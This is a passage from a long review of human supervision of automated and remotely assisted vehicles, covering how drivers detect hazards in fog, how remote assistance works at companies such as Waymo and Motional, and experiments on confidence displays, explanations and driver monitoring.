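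Seeing a stopped car late could delay braking. Suppose a driver adds up the growth in the car's image from the moment it becomes visible, and brakes when the total reaches a fixed level. When the car is d metres away, the total is proportional to 1/d − 1/(distance at which it became visible). At 110 km/h, a driver who can see 300 metres ahead and brakes 80 metres from the car would just manage to stop. With 100 metres of sight, the same driver would brake at 52 metres, about 0.9 seconds later, and hit the car at about 63 km/h. The delay would be shorter for a driver who gives little weight to the earliest, faintest growth.

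Fog could also make drivers step in earlier. A driver who doubts that the cameras can see would start closer to the threshold for stepping in, and one who feels in danger might lower that threshold. If the driver would slow to 80 km/h in fog but the car stays at 110, evidence for stepping in starts to build before any hazard appears. This early mismatch may be the most useful kind, because the driver can act on it while there is still room to stop.

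Zhong and colleagues varied how aggressively the car drove but not how far people could see, so their results don't test these predictions. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) varied lighting and hazard visibility during silent failures, but it analyzed drivers' awareness, trust and physiological signals rather than the build-up of evidence.

An experiment that varies fog and detector accuracy separately could also test the model, if researchers recorded both whether and when drivers brake. If fog mainly slows the build-up of evidence, drivers should brake later for real hazards. If it mainly lowers the threshold for braking, they should brake sooner for real hazards but also brake more often when nothing is there.

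## What changes when the supervisor is remote and sees only through the vehicle's sensors?

A remote assistant doesn't have to take the wheel within seconds, because the vehicle keeps driving or waits while the assistant answers. But the assistant sees the road only through the vehicle's own sensors, over a mobile network, and in most services only after the vehicle has requested help.

### From request to decision

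In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven operators of driverless vehicles how their remote staff work. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, replied by letter, as did May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. Their accounts largely agree on how a request proceeds:

1. The software encounters something ambiguous, such as an unusual road closure. It stops the vehicle, or keeps driving while it waits.
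2. It sends camera images with a question or a proposed plan.
3. A person answers the question, approves the plan or suggests another path.
4. The software checks the answer against what the sensors detect at that moment, then follows, delays or rejects it.

In an example from Motional's letter, a vehicle stops in a congested pick-up area and proposes a plan. A remote assistant may suggest two lane changes instead, but the vehicle will not make them if it detects an object in the way.

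Of the seven, only Tesla also allows a person to steer a vehicle remotely in service. Tesla's letter describes this as a last resort for moving a vehicle out of a bad position, at no more than 10 mph. Waymo has a tool for prompting a stopped vehicle to creep off a fast road at 2 mph, but says nobody has used it outside training.

The companies give several reasons for leaving the final decision to the vehicle. The scene may have changed by the time the remote supervisor's answer arrives. The connection may also fail, and the vehicle should then be able to pull over by itself. Waymo adds that a vehicle able to refuse unsafe guidance is better protected against hackers. It cites a video in which one of its cars waits to take a suggested path because a cyclist is about to enter that path.

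The software can detect a cyclist on its own. But if it has requested help because it can't interpret a scene, it has little basis for rejecting the supervisor's interpretation when that is wrong.

The vehicle also handles collision avoidance, and remote staff may become involved only after a crash. When a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, California, a remote assistant called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. The student reported minor injuries.

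### The same cameras, a few seconds later

A driver in the car sees the road from a different position than the cameras, can lean to see past an obstruction, and can feel the tyres slip. A remote assistant can do none of this. Motional's assistants have only the vehicle's exterior cameras and sensors, and Zoox's get the software's visual and audio inputs along with its planned actions. If fog hides a pedestrian from the camera, the assistant can't see the pedestrian either, so the assistant is likely to make the same errors as the software.

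Remote assistants and the software should make the same errors less often when the image is clear but the software misreads it, as in SAE International's example of the empty bag. Remote assistants are therefore probably better at correcting the software's misreadings than at making up for poor visibility.

The images are also slightly out of date. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. A car at 40 km/h covers about 3 metres in 250 milliseconds. But Waymo says in its letter that the whole exchange, including the person's response time, takes "a matter of seconds" on average. If it took five seconds, the same car would move 56 metres.

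For remote assistance, the person's thinking time matters much more than the network delay. Remote driving is more sensitive to that delay because every steering correction depends on the network. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the companies' replies, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. It found no research or federal standard that sets a delay limit for remote assistance.

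### Turning left in fog

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) has tested whether other sensor data can help when fog spoils the video. *The effects of camera perspective and augmentation on performance, situation awareness* (Schrank, Kaas and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 37 people assisted a simulated driverless shuttle at a city junction. The traffic signal had failed, so the shuttle stopped and requested help with a left turn. Participants watched the oncoming cars, cyclists and pedestrians, waited for a gap and pressed a button to start the turn.

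They did this from three camera perspectives: the driver's view, a third-person view from above and behind the shuttle, and a view from directly overhead. Half the trials took place in fog with 25 metres of visibility. In half of all trials, the display also drew three-dimensional boxes around the relevant road users, representing data from the vehicle's other sensors. Each person completed all 12 combinations twice.

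| Average result | Fog, no boxes | Fog, with boxes | Clear air, with and without boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision rate | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Distance to nearest oncoming vehicle | 18.8 m | 26.3 m | 27.0 m |
| Self-rated situation awareness (−14 to 46) | 10.6 | 23.9 | 25.6 |
| Mental workload (1 to 21) | 17.6 | 12.5 | 10.5 |

With boxes, people did about as well in fog as in clear air. Judging by the published averages, the boxes made almost no difference to collisions or distance in clear air. The researchers define the collision rate as the share of trials with a crash, but some values are above 1, which is impossible for a share. A single turn may have counted as more than one collision.

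Participants took longer to decide with boxes (28.3 seconds on average) than without them (23.5 seconds). Schrank and colleagues suggest that people waited until they were sure they had found everyone they had to yield to, though reading the boxes may also have taken time. Fog had no significant effect on how long people took to send the shuttle across, even though, without boxes, an oncoming car at 40 km/h would have emerged from the fog only about 2.3 seconds away. They may have taken risks because nobody could get hurt.

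Camera perspective had no significant overall effect on collisions, but it mattered in fog:

| Collision rate in fog | No boxes | With boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's view | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| Bird's-eye view | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Third-person view | 0.65 | 0.12 |

The labels for the two raised views may be swapped. The published camera settings place the "third-person" camera 30 metres up, pointing straight down, which is a bird's-eye view. The results also show the third-person view doing worse, but the discussion describes the bird's-eye view as the worse one. A camera 30 metres up would plausibly perform badly when visibility is 25 metres. Until the researchers clarify this, the results are a poor guide to which raised view to use.

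In an earlier DLR study, *Improving road user perception in adverse weather*, Schrank, Wilbrink and colleagues (2025) gave 34 people a similar left-turn task. There too, the boxes reduced collisions and improved situation awareness, particularly in fog. The later experiment is not a fully independent confirmation, because much the same team ran it with a similar task. Of its 37 participants, 21 had taken part in remote operation studies before, possibly including the earlier one.

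The 2026 experiment had no condition with a missing or wrong box, so it shows how much a person gains from a detector that works perfectly in fog. Real sensors do not work perfectly in fog, and a remote assistant who has learned to look for boxes could send the vehicle towards someone the sensors have missed.

### Correcting the machine's reading of a pedestrian

The person's job is even narrower in cooperative recognition. Kuribayashi, Takeuchi and colleagues (2023) designed a system in which the operator corrects what the software has recognised and leaves the driving to the vehicle (*Recognition Assistance Interface for Human-Automation Cooperation in Pedestrian Risk Prediction*).

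The software sorts pedestrians by how likely they seem to cross the road. It handles the clear cases itself and treats every ambiguous pedestrian as a risk, so by default the car prepares to slow down or stop. The operator sees the ambiguous pedestrians on a display and dismisses those who don't intend to cross.

This design gives the machine a lenient detection threshold and has the operator dismiss false alarms. If the operator doesn't respond to a false alarm, the car slows needlessly. If the operator dismisses someone who then steps out, a separate short-range detector should trigger emergency braking. Kuribayashi and colleagues chose this design so that the operator doesn't have to notice what the machine has missed.

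A simulator experiment with 18 people compared the interface with taking over the controls. With the interface, people intervened more accurately, found the task easier and kept the car's movement steadier. However, showing them what the software had recognised could also divide their attention and make their interventions worse. The results suggest that a touchscreen can reduce this problem by showing the information in the same place as the object to be selected.

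The people in the test supervised from a driving simulator, so it did not test remote staff working with delayed video. It also covered pedestrians whose intentions were unclear, rather than those the cameras could barely see. If fog hides a pedestrian, the system may not produce an ambiguous result for the operator to correct.

*Hybrid Eyes* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2022) points out that detectors often fail to identify when their output is uncertain, which makes it hard for them to request help. In its system, the driver can mark another vehicle as a hazard without waiting for a request, by looking at it and double-tapping the steering wheel. The car then plans for that vehicle to change lanes. In a simulator study with 15 people, this improved the automation's driving on motorways. But it depends on someone watching the road, and a remote assistant who waits for requests isn't doing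 that.

### The school buses in Austin

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that Texas officials alleged Waymo vehicles had illegally passed school buses at least 19 times between the start of the school year and a recall in December 2025. NHTSA had opened an investigation in October. On 10 December, Waymo notified the agency that it was recalling 3,067 vehicles to update their software.

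The clearest evidence of what remote staff did comes from an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026, after the recall. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account of the incident, based partly on video. It was daylight and the weather was clear. A school bus had stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended.

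An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. Three cars then passed the bus in the adjacent lane. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another car had passed, an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then passed the bus without a crash, while the bus's stop arms were still out.

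The software had stopped correctly, then moved off after a person gave it a wrong answer. In the Japanese design, emergency braking is supposed to limit the harm when a person wrongly dismisses a detection. Braking offers less protection here, because a school bus's stop arm can require a car to wait even when nothing is in its path.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey argues that the incident casts doubt on the companies' assurances that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. The incident shows that Waymo's vehicle could act on a wrong answer about what a scene meant, but not that it would follow advice to drive into an obstacle it had detected.

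Markey's office also asks whether the assistant had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delayed the images. The lack of a US licence is an unlikely explanation, because the staff Waymo allows to work with a foreign licence are in the Philippines, not Michigan. A typical delay of 150 milliseconds wouldn't explain the answer either, since the stop arms were still out when the car moved off. In its account, published on 3 March, the NTSB doesn't say which images the assistant saw or how long they had to look. It had not yet determined a probable cause.

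That account establishes remote staff's role in only one incident. It also mentions a 14 January incident with a bus on a special-needs route, but not whether an assistant was involved. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports that a Waymo vehicle also passed a school bus on 25 March. These documents don't show whether remote staff contributed to the incidents before the recall.

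Waymo says its updates have "meaningfully improved" how its vehicles behave around school buses, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). The company met the school district in December to review the collection of data on different light patterns. In the critical commentary *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman says that the district asked Waymo to suspend service during school-bus hours and that Waymo refused.

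### What the operators disclose

The companies were more open about where their staff work than about what they do.

| Company | Location of remote staff | One-way delay disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | None |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 ms; worst case 500 ms |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 ms to the assistant, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | United States | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Texas and California | None |
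| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | Median 150 ms (US) and 250 ms (abroad) |
| Zoox | United States | Worst case 333 ms |

About half of Waymo's remote assistants are in the Philippines. They must hold a licence recognised there, and Waymo trains them on the road rules where its vehicles operate. Markey's office considers overseas staffing an unnecessary risk, partly because of the longer delay. An extra 100 milliseconds is small compared with the seconds an assistant takes to answer, so differences in training and knowledge of local roads probably matter more.

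All seven companies declined to disclose how often remote staff intervene. Waymo says that requests per mile have fallen and that its software resolves most requests before anyone answers. It argues that the number of requests is a poor measure of performance, since the software can request advice even when it could confidently proceed, and some requests concern only whether the car is clean. But Markey also asked what share of requests changed the vehicle's driving plan, and Waymo treated that figure as confidential.

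Waymo's staffing gives a loose upper limit on how many requests its remote assistants answer. If each request took 30 seconds and all 70 assistants on duty worked without pause, they could answer about 1.4 million a week, or one for every 3 miles the fleet drives. The true rate could be far lower. Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6% now, but those percentages don't show whether the total number of interactions has fallen.

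The letters also give no error rates. Waymo measures how accurately and quickly its assistants answer, but its letter includes neither result. In 2025, Waymo commissioned an audit by the certification company TÜV SÜD, which confirmed that Waymo's policies and practices followed an industry guide to remote assistance. Motional says remote assistance has never contributed to a crash or near miss involving its vehicles. Waymo and May Mobility declined to provide details of any such events, citing commercial confidentiality.

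## Does it help to show people what the machine sees and how sure it is?

In fog, an empty display is weak evidence that the road is clear. Researchers have tried giving drivers more information, such as outlines around detected road users, a confidence figure, the car's planned path or a spoken reason for braking. They argue that drivers who know what the detector has found, and with what confidence, can override it only where it is unreliable.

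Most tests of these displays measure trust, not whether people override at the right moments. Higher trust is an improvement only if people trusted the machine too little before. A display that makes the driver more trusting could do harm if the detector has just missed a pedestrian.

### Why a graded signal should help

In the earlier fog example, the detector caught 60% of pedestrians, and a driver who followed the two-cutoff rule braked for 36% of those it missed. Suppose the car keeps the same alarm but also shows a faint mark for weaker candidates. Engineers could set a lower threshold for the mark so that 85% of pedestrians trigger either an alarm or a mark. The mark would appear for 25% of pedestrians and, if the detector's scores for pedestrians and for empty moments follow bell-shaped curves with the same spread, in 14% of empty moments.

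| What the driver sees when there is no alarm | Evidence it provides | Brakes for a pedestrian | Brakes when the road is empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, in a car without faint marks | 2.4 to 1 against a hazard | 36% | 9% |
| A faint mark | 1.7 to 1 for a hazard | 85% | 52% |
| Nothing, in a car with faint marks | 5.4 to 1 against a hazard | 12% | 1% |

With the marks, the driver would brake for 58% of the pedestrians who trigger no alarm, instead of 36%. The driver would still brake needlessly in about 9% of the moments with no pedestrian and no alarm. The marks give the driver information that a yes-or-no alarm leaves out, though the detector is no better.

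The calculation assumes that the driver knows how reliable a faint mark is and that the driver and the detector make errors independently. Even if both assumptions hold, the display can't mark a pedestrian who is completely hidden from the sensors.

### Does the machine's confidence track its correctness?

Showing a detector's confidence, whether as a faint mark or a figure, is useful only if that confidence tends to be lower when the detector is wrong. Li and Steyvers tested how much this matters in an online experiment with 110 people. Participants watched three-second animations of coloured dots and judged which of four colours was most common. They then saw an AI's answer and its confidence, and could change their own answer before learning the correct one. Each person completed 100 trials with one of five AIs.

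Li and Steyvers measured how well each AI's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones, using the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 50% means the confidence separates them no better than chance, and 100% means it separates them perfectly.

They also derived the accuracy of a person who follows the AI above the switch-point and keeps their own answer below it:

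best accuracy = h × [mΦ(r) + (1 − m)Φ(r + d)] + m × [1 − Φ(r)]

r = [logit(h) − logit(m)] / d − d/2

Here h is the person's accuracy when working alone, m is the AI's accuracy, and d is the gap between the AI's typical confidence when it is right and when it is wrong, in standard deviations on a log-odds scale. Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve below x, and logit(x) is ln[x/(1 − x)]. The first term covers cases where the person keeps their own answer, and the second covers cases where they follow the AI.

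The last column of the table shows the result of applying this formula to each group's average accuracy. When the AI's confidence gives no information about whether it is right, the best policy is to follow either the person or the AI, whichever is more accurate.

| AI's accuracy | How well its confidence separates right from wrong | People alone | People with the AI | Best accuracy by the formula |
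|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 50% | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 76% | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 89% | 53% | 73% | 75% |
| 66% | 99% | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 99% | 57% | 78% | 78% |

People made better decisions when the AI's confidence was more informative, even though its accuracy stayed at 66%. An AI that was right only 55% of the time helped people reach the same accuracy as the best of the 66% AIs, because they could tell from its confidence when to ignore it. People came close to the formula's benchmark, which is only rough because it treats every trial as equally hard for the person.

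Participants in this study were much better at telling right advice from wrong than people in the datasets that Berger and colleagues reanalysed. They probably learned how reliable the AI's confidence was by seeing the correct answer after each of 100 trials. Drivers rarely find out whether a faint detection in the fog was a person, so they can't learn this in the same way.

A detector can also be overconfident. If it shows 90% confidence in reports that are right only 60% of the time, a driver who is 75% sure of their own view would wrongly defer to it. Li and Steyvers note that engineers can often correct overconfidence afterwards by rescaling the confidence scores, but that making the scores better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones typically requires changes to the model or its training. Rescaling based on clear conditions may also be wrong in fog. In Pettersen and Zhu's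 tests, average confidence gave little warning of failures caused by lighting.

Drivers also need to see the system's confidence early enough to act on it. In the Philadelphia crash, the Ford first detected the stopped car 0.4 seconds before impact, too late for any display to help.

### Gauges and warning symbols

One of the simplest displays is a gauge of the system's overall reliability. Helldin and colleagues tested one in snow in 2013. *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction* (Jansen, Colley and colleagues, 2025) reports that the gauge reduced trust, possibly because its bars didn't show why the system was uncertain. It also describes a 2013 study by Beller and colleagues, in which a human-like symbol signalling that the system was near its limits improved trust and situation awareness.

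These two displays had opposite effects on trust, but both could have been useful. Drivers should trust a system less when snow impairs it, and a system that accurately shows its limits may warrant more trust the rest of the time. Changes in trust alone don't show whether drivers overrode the system at the right moments.

*A Transparency Paradox?* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2024) cites a study by Kunze and colleagues in which an uncertainty display that drivers could take in with their peripheral vision reduced their workload and improved their takeovers. This may be because drivers didn't have to look down to read it. At 110 km/h, a car travels 31 metres during a one-second look at a gauge, nearly a third of the road the driver can see when visibility is 100 metres. But Jansen and colleagues cite a study by Peintner and colleagues in which bars and percentages reduced trust and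 made interactions take longer.

Jansen and colleagues showed 50 people videos of real drives from a passenger's viewpoint every morning and evening for three days. Coloured overlays marked road users and signs, and icons above pedestrians showed whether the software expected them to cross. The researchers used real neural networks and left their mistakes in, so an overlay might not fit its object or an icon might show a wrong prediction.

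Trust and perceived safety rose over the three days and were higher in the evening sessions. People had mixed reactions to inconsistent detections and predictions. They wanted to see the car's intended path and to be able to intervene.

This study found that trust rose, but it couldn't test whether people got better at overriding the vehicle, because they were watching a video and couldn't take control. Growing familiarity could explain part of the increase. The increase may also be a concern, because the overlays contained errors throughout.

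### Highlighted detections and planned paths

The 2026 experiment in *From Awareness to Intent* comes closer to the driver's task because it tested displays during silent failures. Forty-eight drivers supervised a simulated Level 2 car, half by day and half by night. A head-up display, which projects images onto the driver's view of the road, showed one of four things:

- no added information
- labelled boxes around detected objects
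- the car's planned path for the next three to five seconds
- both boxes and path

Each driver encountered six hazards, three in plain view and three hidden at first, for instance behind a parked car. The system missed all six and gave no alert. Each time, the box around the hazard was missing, the planned path ran through it, or both.

Showing boxes alone raised drivers' ratings of their own situation awareness by about 0.6 points, where the average rating was 5.2. Showing the planned path raised trust by about 16 points and the combined display raised it by about 21, where the average was 46. Neither the boxes nor the path had a significant direct effect on whether drivers took over in time, which they did in about 85% of the analysed events.

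The researchers argue that the displays helped indirectly by raising drivers' awareness, which made a successful takeover more likely. Their statistical model supports this link for all three displays. But drivers rated their awareness after each event, so those who had just avoided a crash may have rated it higher for that reason. The model's direct and indirect estimates also add up to almost no overall effect for the planned path, and to a positive but uncertain effect for boxes alone.

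The planned path therefore raised trust without clearly improving takeovers, in a test where the car failed in every critical situation. Boxes look more promising, but the evidence that they improved overrides is weak. The experiment didn't measure needless takeovers, which a display could also cause. With only 12 drivers per display, it was also too small to test whether any display worked better at night.

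The researchers write in their discussion that awareness was higher at night, but their tables show it was lower. The tables fit the drivers' performance, since drivers took over successfully less often at night and had about 0.6 seconds less to spare when they did.

In Victor and colleagues' experiments, some drivers hit an object they were looking at. If the car had displayed boxes around other objects but not this one, they might have realised that it would not react. But a driver has to see a hazard before noticing that its box is missing. In fog, a driver may see neither a pedestrian nor a box, and so would not notice that the car had missed someone.

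### What highlighting does to attention

Boxes around detected objects can draw a driver's eyes away from everything else. Suppose, with invented figures, that a driver notices 80% of pedestrians in time without a display. With one, the driver notices 90% of the pedestrians it highlights but only 60% of the others.

| | Clear air: detector catches 95% | Fog: detector catches 60% |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver notices, without highlighting** | 80% | 80% |
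| **Driver notices, with highlighting** | 89% | 78% |
| **Both miss, without highlighting** | 1% | 8% |
| **Both miss, with highlighting** | 2% | 16% |

With highlighting, drivers notice more pedestrians in clear air but slightly fewer in fog. If the car brakes reliably for everyone it detects, however, the pedestrians in danger are those that both car and driver miss, and highlighting doubles their number in both conditions. A study that measures only how quickly drivers notice highlighted hazards would not show this increase.

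The size of the real effect is uncertain. In the earlier experiment with warnings that appeared to float on the road, novices who had got used to them were slower to notice an unmarked pedestrian by day but not at night. The combined display in *From Awareness to Intent* also produced lower awareness than boxes alone. The researchers suggest that too much visual information may have interfered, but they didn't measure where drivers looked.

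### Spoken and written explanations

An explanation can give the reason for an action, such as "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2025), in *What Did My Car Say?*, tested what happens when such explanations are wrong. They showed 232 people simulated drives online, with each explanation spoken and written on the dashboard display. Each person saw nine drives in three versions. One version had an accurate explanation, one gave the wrong reason, such as a cyclist instead of a pedestrian, and one gave the wrong action and the wrong reason. The car drove identically and correctly in all three.

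| | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would rely on the car instead of taking control | 37% | 24% | 16% |
| Comfort with relying on it (0–10) | 4.6 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Confidence in its driving (0–10) | 5.2 | 3.7 | 2.8 |

Kaufman and colleagues were surprised that people rated the driving worse when only the explanation had changed. That reaction may be reasonable, because a passenger can't tell what caused an error in the explanation. If the car announces a cyclist when a pedestrian is crossing, the detector may have misclassified the pedestrian, and its next mistake could matter more. But the fault may lie only in the software that composes the sentences, in which case the error is weak evidence of a problem with the detector.

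Seeing the same drive three times may have made the errors stand out more than they would on a real journey. The participants were also mostly young (average age 24), and they only said whether they would take control. Their answers show that wrong explanations make people less willing to rely on a car, but they don't show whether accurate explanations lead to better overrides.

Omeiza and colleagues varied how much the explanations revealed about the detector's errors. Thirty-nine people each took three rides of about four minutes in a virtual-reality simulator. On one ride, vague explanations referred to "vehicles" and "road users", which hid any misclassification. The explanations on the other two rides used specific terms. On one of these rides, 1 of the 22 explanations was wrong, and on the other, 12 of the 24 were wrong. None of the errors affected the driving.

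| Average rating (1–7) | Vague | Specific, 5% errors | Specific, 50% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety | 4.9 | 4.9 | 3.9 |
| Anxiety | 2.8 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| Wish to take control | 2.8 | 3.3 | 3.9 |

Passengers were significantly more anxious on the ride with frequent visible errors than on the rides with rare errors or vague explanations. They also wanted to take control significantly more than on the ride with vague explanations, but the difference from the ride with rare errors was not significant. They couldn't take over, so the experiment doesn't show what they would have done.

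Omeiza and colleagues conclude that passengers prefer specific explanations when the car's perception is accurate. A passenger who has no role in driving gains little from worrying about harmless errors. But for a supervising driver, frequent misclassifications are a reason to watch the road more closely, and vague explanations would hide these errors. Overriding the car on these rides would still have been a mistake, since it was driving correctly.

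Fog makes explanations harder to check. Jansen and colleagues cite work by Woide and colleagues showing that a display of detected vehicles builds trust only when people can compare it with what they see. A driver who hears "pedestrian ahead" and sees only fog can't tell whether the radar has detected someone or the detector is wrong.

### Prompts that appear only when trust looks wrong

People may ignore information that is always on the screen. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, compared a reliability indicator that was always visible with prompts that appeared only when people seemed to be relying too much on a machine. Participants flew a simulated drone along a road and, at each checkpoint, could inspect the image for potholes themselves or leave that to the drone.

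In Okamura and Yamada's study, a drone's automatic inspections were right 90% of the time in good weather and 50% in a storm. People inspecting manually were right about 86% of the time in the storm, so they should have switched to manual inspection then. The software detected overreliance when a person chose automatic inspection, had also chosen it at one or more of the previous two checkpoints, and would have been more accurate working alone. It then displayed or played a prompt.

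The results cover 116 people who inspected at least 15 checkpoints. All of them could see the reliability indicator.

| Prompt | Manual inspection in good weather | Manual inspection in the storm | d′ in the storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 0.38 |
| Warning sign | 11% | 37% | 0.52 |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 0.61 |
| Message: "This choice might not be a good idea." | 17% | 63% | 0.92 |
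| Drone with cartoon eyes | 20% | 37% | 0.54 |

Without a prompt, people did not significantly change their behaviour when the storm began, even though the indicator showed the drone's reliability falling and they could see and hear the weather. Only the written message led to significantly more manual inspections and significantly higher sensitivity (d′) than no prompt. The share of correct inspections rose from 60% to 72% with the message, but the differences in accuracy between the groups were not significant.

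This is the clearest evidence here that information can change what people do, not only how they feel. However, the constant indicator may have failed partly because people had little time to learn what it meant. Okamura and Yamada also cite earlier research in which continuously updated confidence information improved performance.

The prompts were always justified, because the experimenters knew that people were better than the drone in the storm. A car would have to estimate both its own reliability and the driver's. If its software failed to detect that fog had degraded its perception, no prompt would appear.

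People in the drone task also inspected the dark, foggy storm images about as accurately as the earlier ones, but drivers in real fog may do much worse than in clear air. In the earlier fog example, the driver's d′ is 1 and the detector's is about 1.9, so a prompt based only on which performs better alone would not call for the driver to intervene. Yet the driver can still catch some of the detector's misses, so the prompt should encourage the driver to slow down and look, rather than to choose between person and machine.

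### Choosing how much to show

Engineers could continuously adjust how much information a system shows. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that does this in a simulated search of buildings. Before entering each building, a person chose light or heavy armour with advice from a robot that was right 70% of the time. The robot gave a recommendation alone, a recommendation with a danger reading, or both with seven thermal images.

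The controller can't observe trust or workload directly, so it estimates them in a repeating cycle:

1. It records whether the person followed the last recommendation and how long they took.
2. It updates the probability that trust is high or low, based on whether the person complied, and the probability that workload is high or low, based on response time.
3. For each amount of information, it predicts how trust and workload would change, given the recommendation and whether the last one was right.
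4. It selects the amount with the best expected result, counting both the harm from wrong decisions and the time spent deciding.

This is a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard method for choosing actions when the important state is hidden. Akash and colleagues fitted the model to data from 196 people. It starts with an 87% probability that trust is high. People with high trust followed the robot 98% of the time, and people with low trust rejected its advice 99.7% of the time. By Bayes' theorem, one rejection lowers the estimated probability of high trust to 13%.

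The penalties in the task show why more information can be worth the time it takes. Searching a building took 3 seconds in light armour and 7 in heavy, but meeting gunmen in light armour added 20 seconds. Half of the buildings contained gunmen, and the chance was still 30% after the robot reported that a building was safe. Light armour therefore took 9 seconds on average in those buildings (0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23), compared with 7 for heavy. People who saw only the recommendation should have worn heavy armour whatever the robot reported. The thermal images gave people a way to judge which reports to believe.

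Showing everything was not always best. The full report was usually the most likely to lower high trust, but it also tended to keep workload high. Akash and colleagues attribute the drop in trust to people being able to check the images and avoid following wrong advice. When workload was already high, the intermediate report was more likely to reduce it than the bare one, perhaps because the bare one left people unsure what to do. Akash and colleagues compared three control policies with an aid that didn't adapt, and concluded that adjusting the information to people's trust and workload can optimise joint performance.

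Trust would be harder to estimate in a car. In the model, only trust determines whether a person complies, but a driver may brake because they have seen a pedestrian. The controller would then treat a correct override as distrust and might change the display at a bad moment. A Level 2 car also makes few explicit recommendations, and a driver who does nothing for ten minutes may be watching carefully or not at all. Driver monitoring could supply some of the missing evidence.

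### What to show in fog

The most useful information for a driver in fog is probably how far away the detector can currently pick up objects, not a list of the objects it has found. This is an inference from the two-cutoff rule and the experiments above, not from a test of such a display.

A list helps with objects the detector has found, particularly if radar can detect them beyond the driver's sight. In the DLR experiment, boxes around road users greatly reduced remote assistants' collisions in fog, but the simulated detector never missed anyone. The driver of a supervised car most needs to know how much an empty display is worth. Suppose that fog limits a detector to 50 metres, and that its false alarm rate is 1%:

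| Part of the road | Detector's hit rate | What an empty display is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Within 50 m | 95% | 20 to 1 against a hazard |
| Beyond 50 m | 5% | Almost nothing |

An average hit rate of about 60% or a single reliability gauge could conceal this difference. A driver who knows the detector's range knows which part of the road it covers. If the driver can see 100 metres and the detector covers only the first 50, the driver alone is watching the rest. If radar extends the range to 200 metres, an empty display gives the driver some information about road they can't see.

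A driver who takes the average 2.7 seconds to take over can stop within the 50-metre detection range only if the car is going 47 km/h or slower. The car could show that maximum speed beside the set speed, or lower the set speed itself, so the driver wouldn't have to calculate it. Okamura and Yamada's results suggest that a short message such as "Pedestrian detection limited to 50 metres. Slow down." would be more likely than a number on a screen to change what drivers do.

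Measuring the range is the difficult part. A car can record how far away it first detects lane markings, signs and other vehicles, but it may not detect a pedestrian in dark clothes until much closer. The display should therefore show the range for the road user who is hardest to detect, with an allowance for error. If the software overestimates that range, the driver will trust an empty display at distances where the car could miss such a pedestrian.

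## What else can make human supervision work, and what should count as proof that it does?

A message telling the driver to slow down works only if the driver reads it and obeys. Carmakers can also monitor the driver, have the driver and the system steer together, restrict where and at what speeds the system can be used, or let the car brake and stop by itself. Each measure prevents some failures and can cause others, and there is little evidence on how any of them performs in fog.

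### Watching the driver

A driver monitoring system usually has an infrared camera aimed at the driver's face. Software estimates where the head and eyes are pointing, assigns each glance to a zone such as the windscreen, the centre screen or the driver's lap, and starts a timer when the gaze leaves the road. If the driver looks away for too long, the car displays a message and then adds a sound or vibration.

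Many earlier cars relied on a sensor that measured the force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel, which is weak evidence of attention. Before a fatal 2016 crash in Williston, Florida, a Tesla had steered itself for 37 minutes of the trip. According to the NTSB, the sensor detected the driver's hands for only 25 seconds of that time. The IIHS now tests whether drivers can fool such systems by attaching a weight to the wheel.

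A camera is better, but Ford's version rated both drivers in the BlueCruise crashes as attentive just before impact. Euro NCAP sets stricter conditions for its top safety ratings. The system must detect:

- a single look away from the road of more than 3 seconds
- repeated short glances away that add up to 10 seconds within a 30-second period, with the count resetting only after the driver looks at the road for 2 seconds
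- phone use, including a phone held near the top of the steering wheel

These limits would probably have given the San Antonio driver an earlier warning. His last alert came 8 seconds before impact, after he had looked away for either 5 or 8 seconds, so a 3-second limit would have triggered it 2 to 5 seconds earlier. But he looked away again after both alerts, so an earlier one might not have kept his eyes on the road.

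Gaze can show that a driver isn't watching, but not that the driver has understood what is there, as the crashes in Victor and colleagues' track experiments showed. This limitation is worse in fog, where a driver can stare at the windscreen and satisfy every gaze rule without being able to see a pedestrian.

One drawback of monitoring is that frequent alerts can become routine. The NTSB cites a study on public roads in which drivers using a hands-on system got a first warning to put their hands back on the wheel every 3.2 miles on average. Some drivers may learn to glance at the road just often enough to avoid alerts, which would improve the monitoring data without making them more attentive.

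### Sharing the steering

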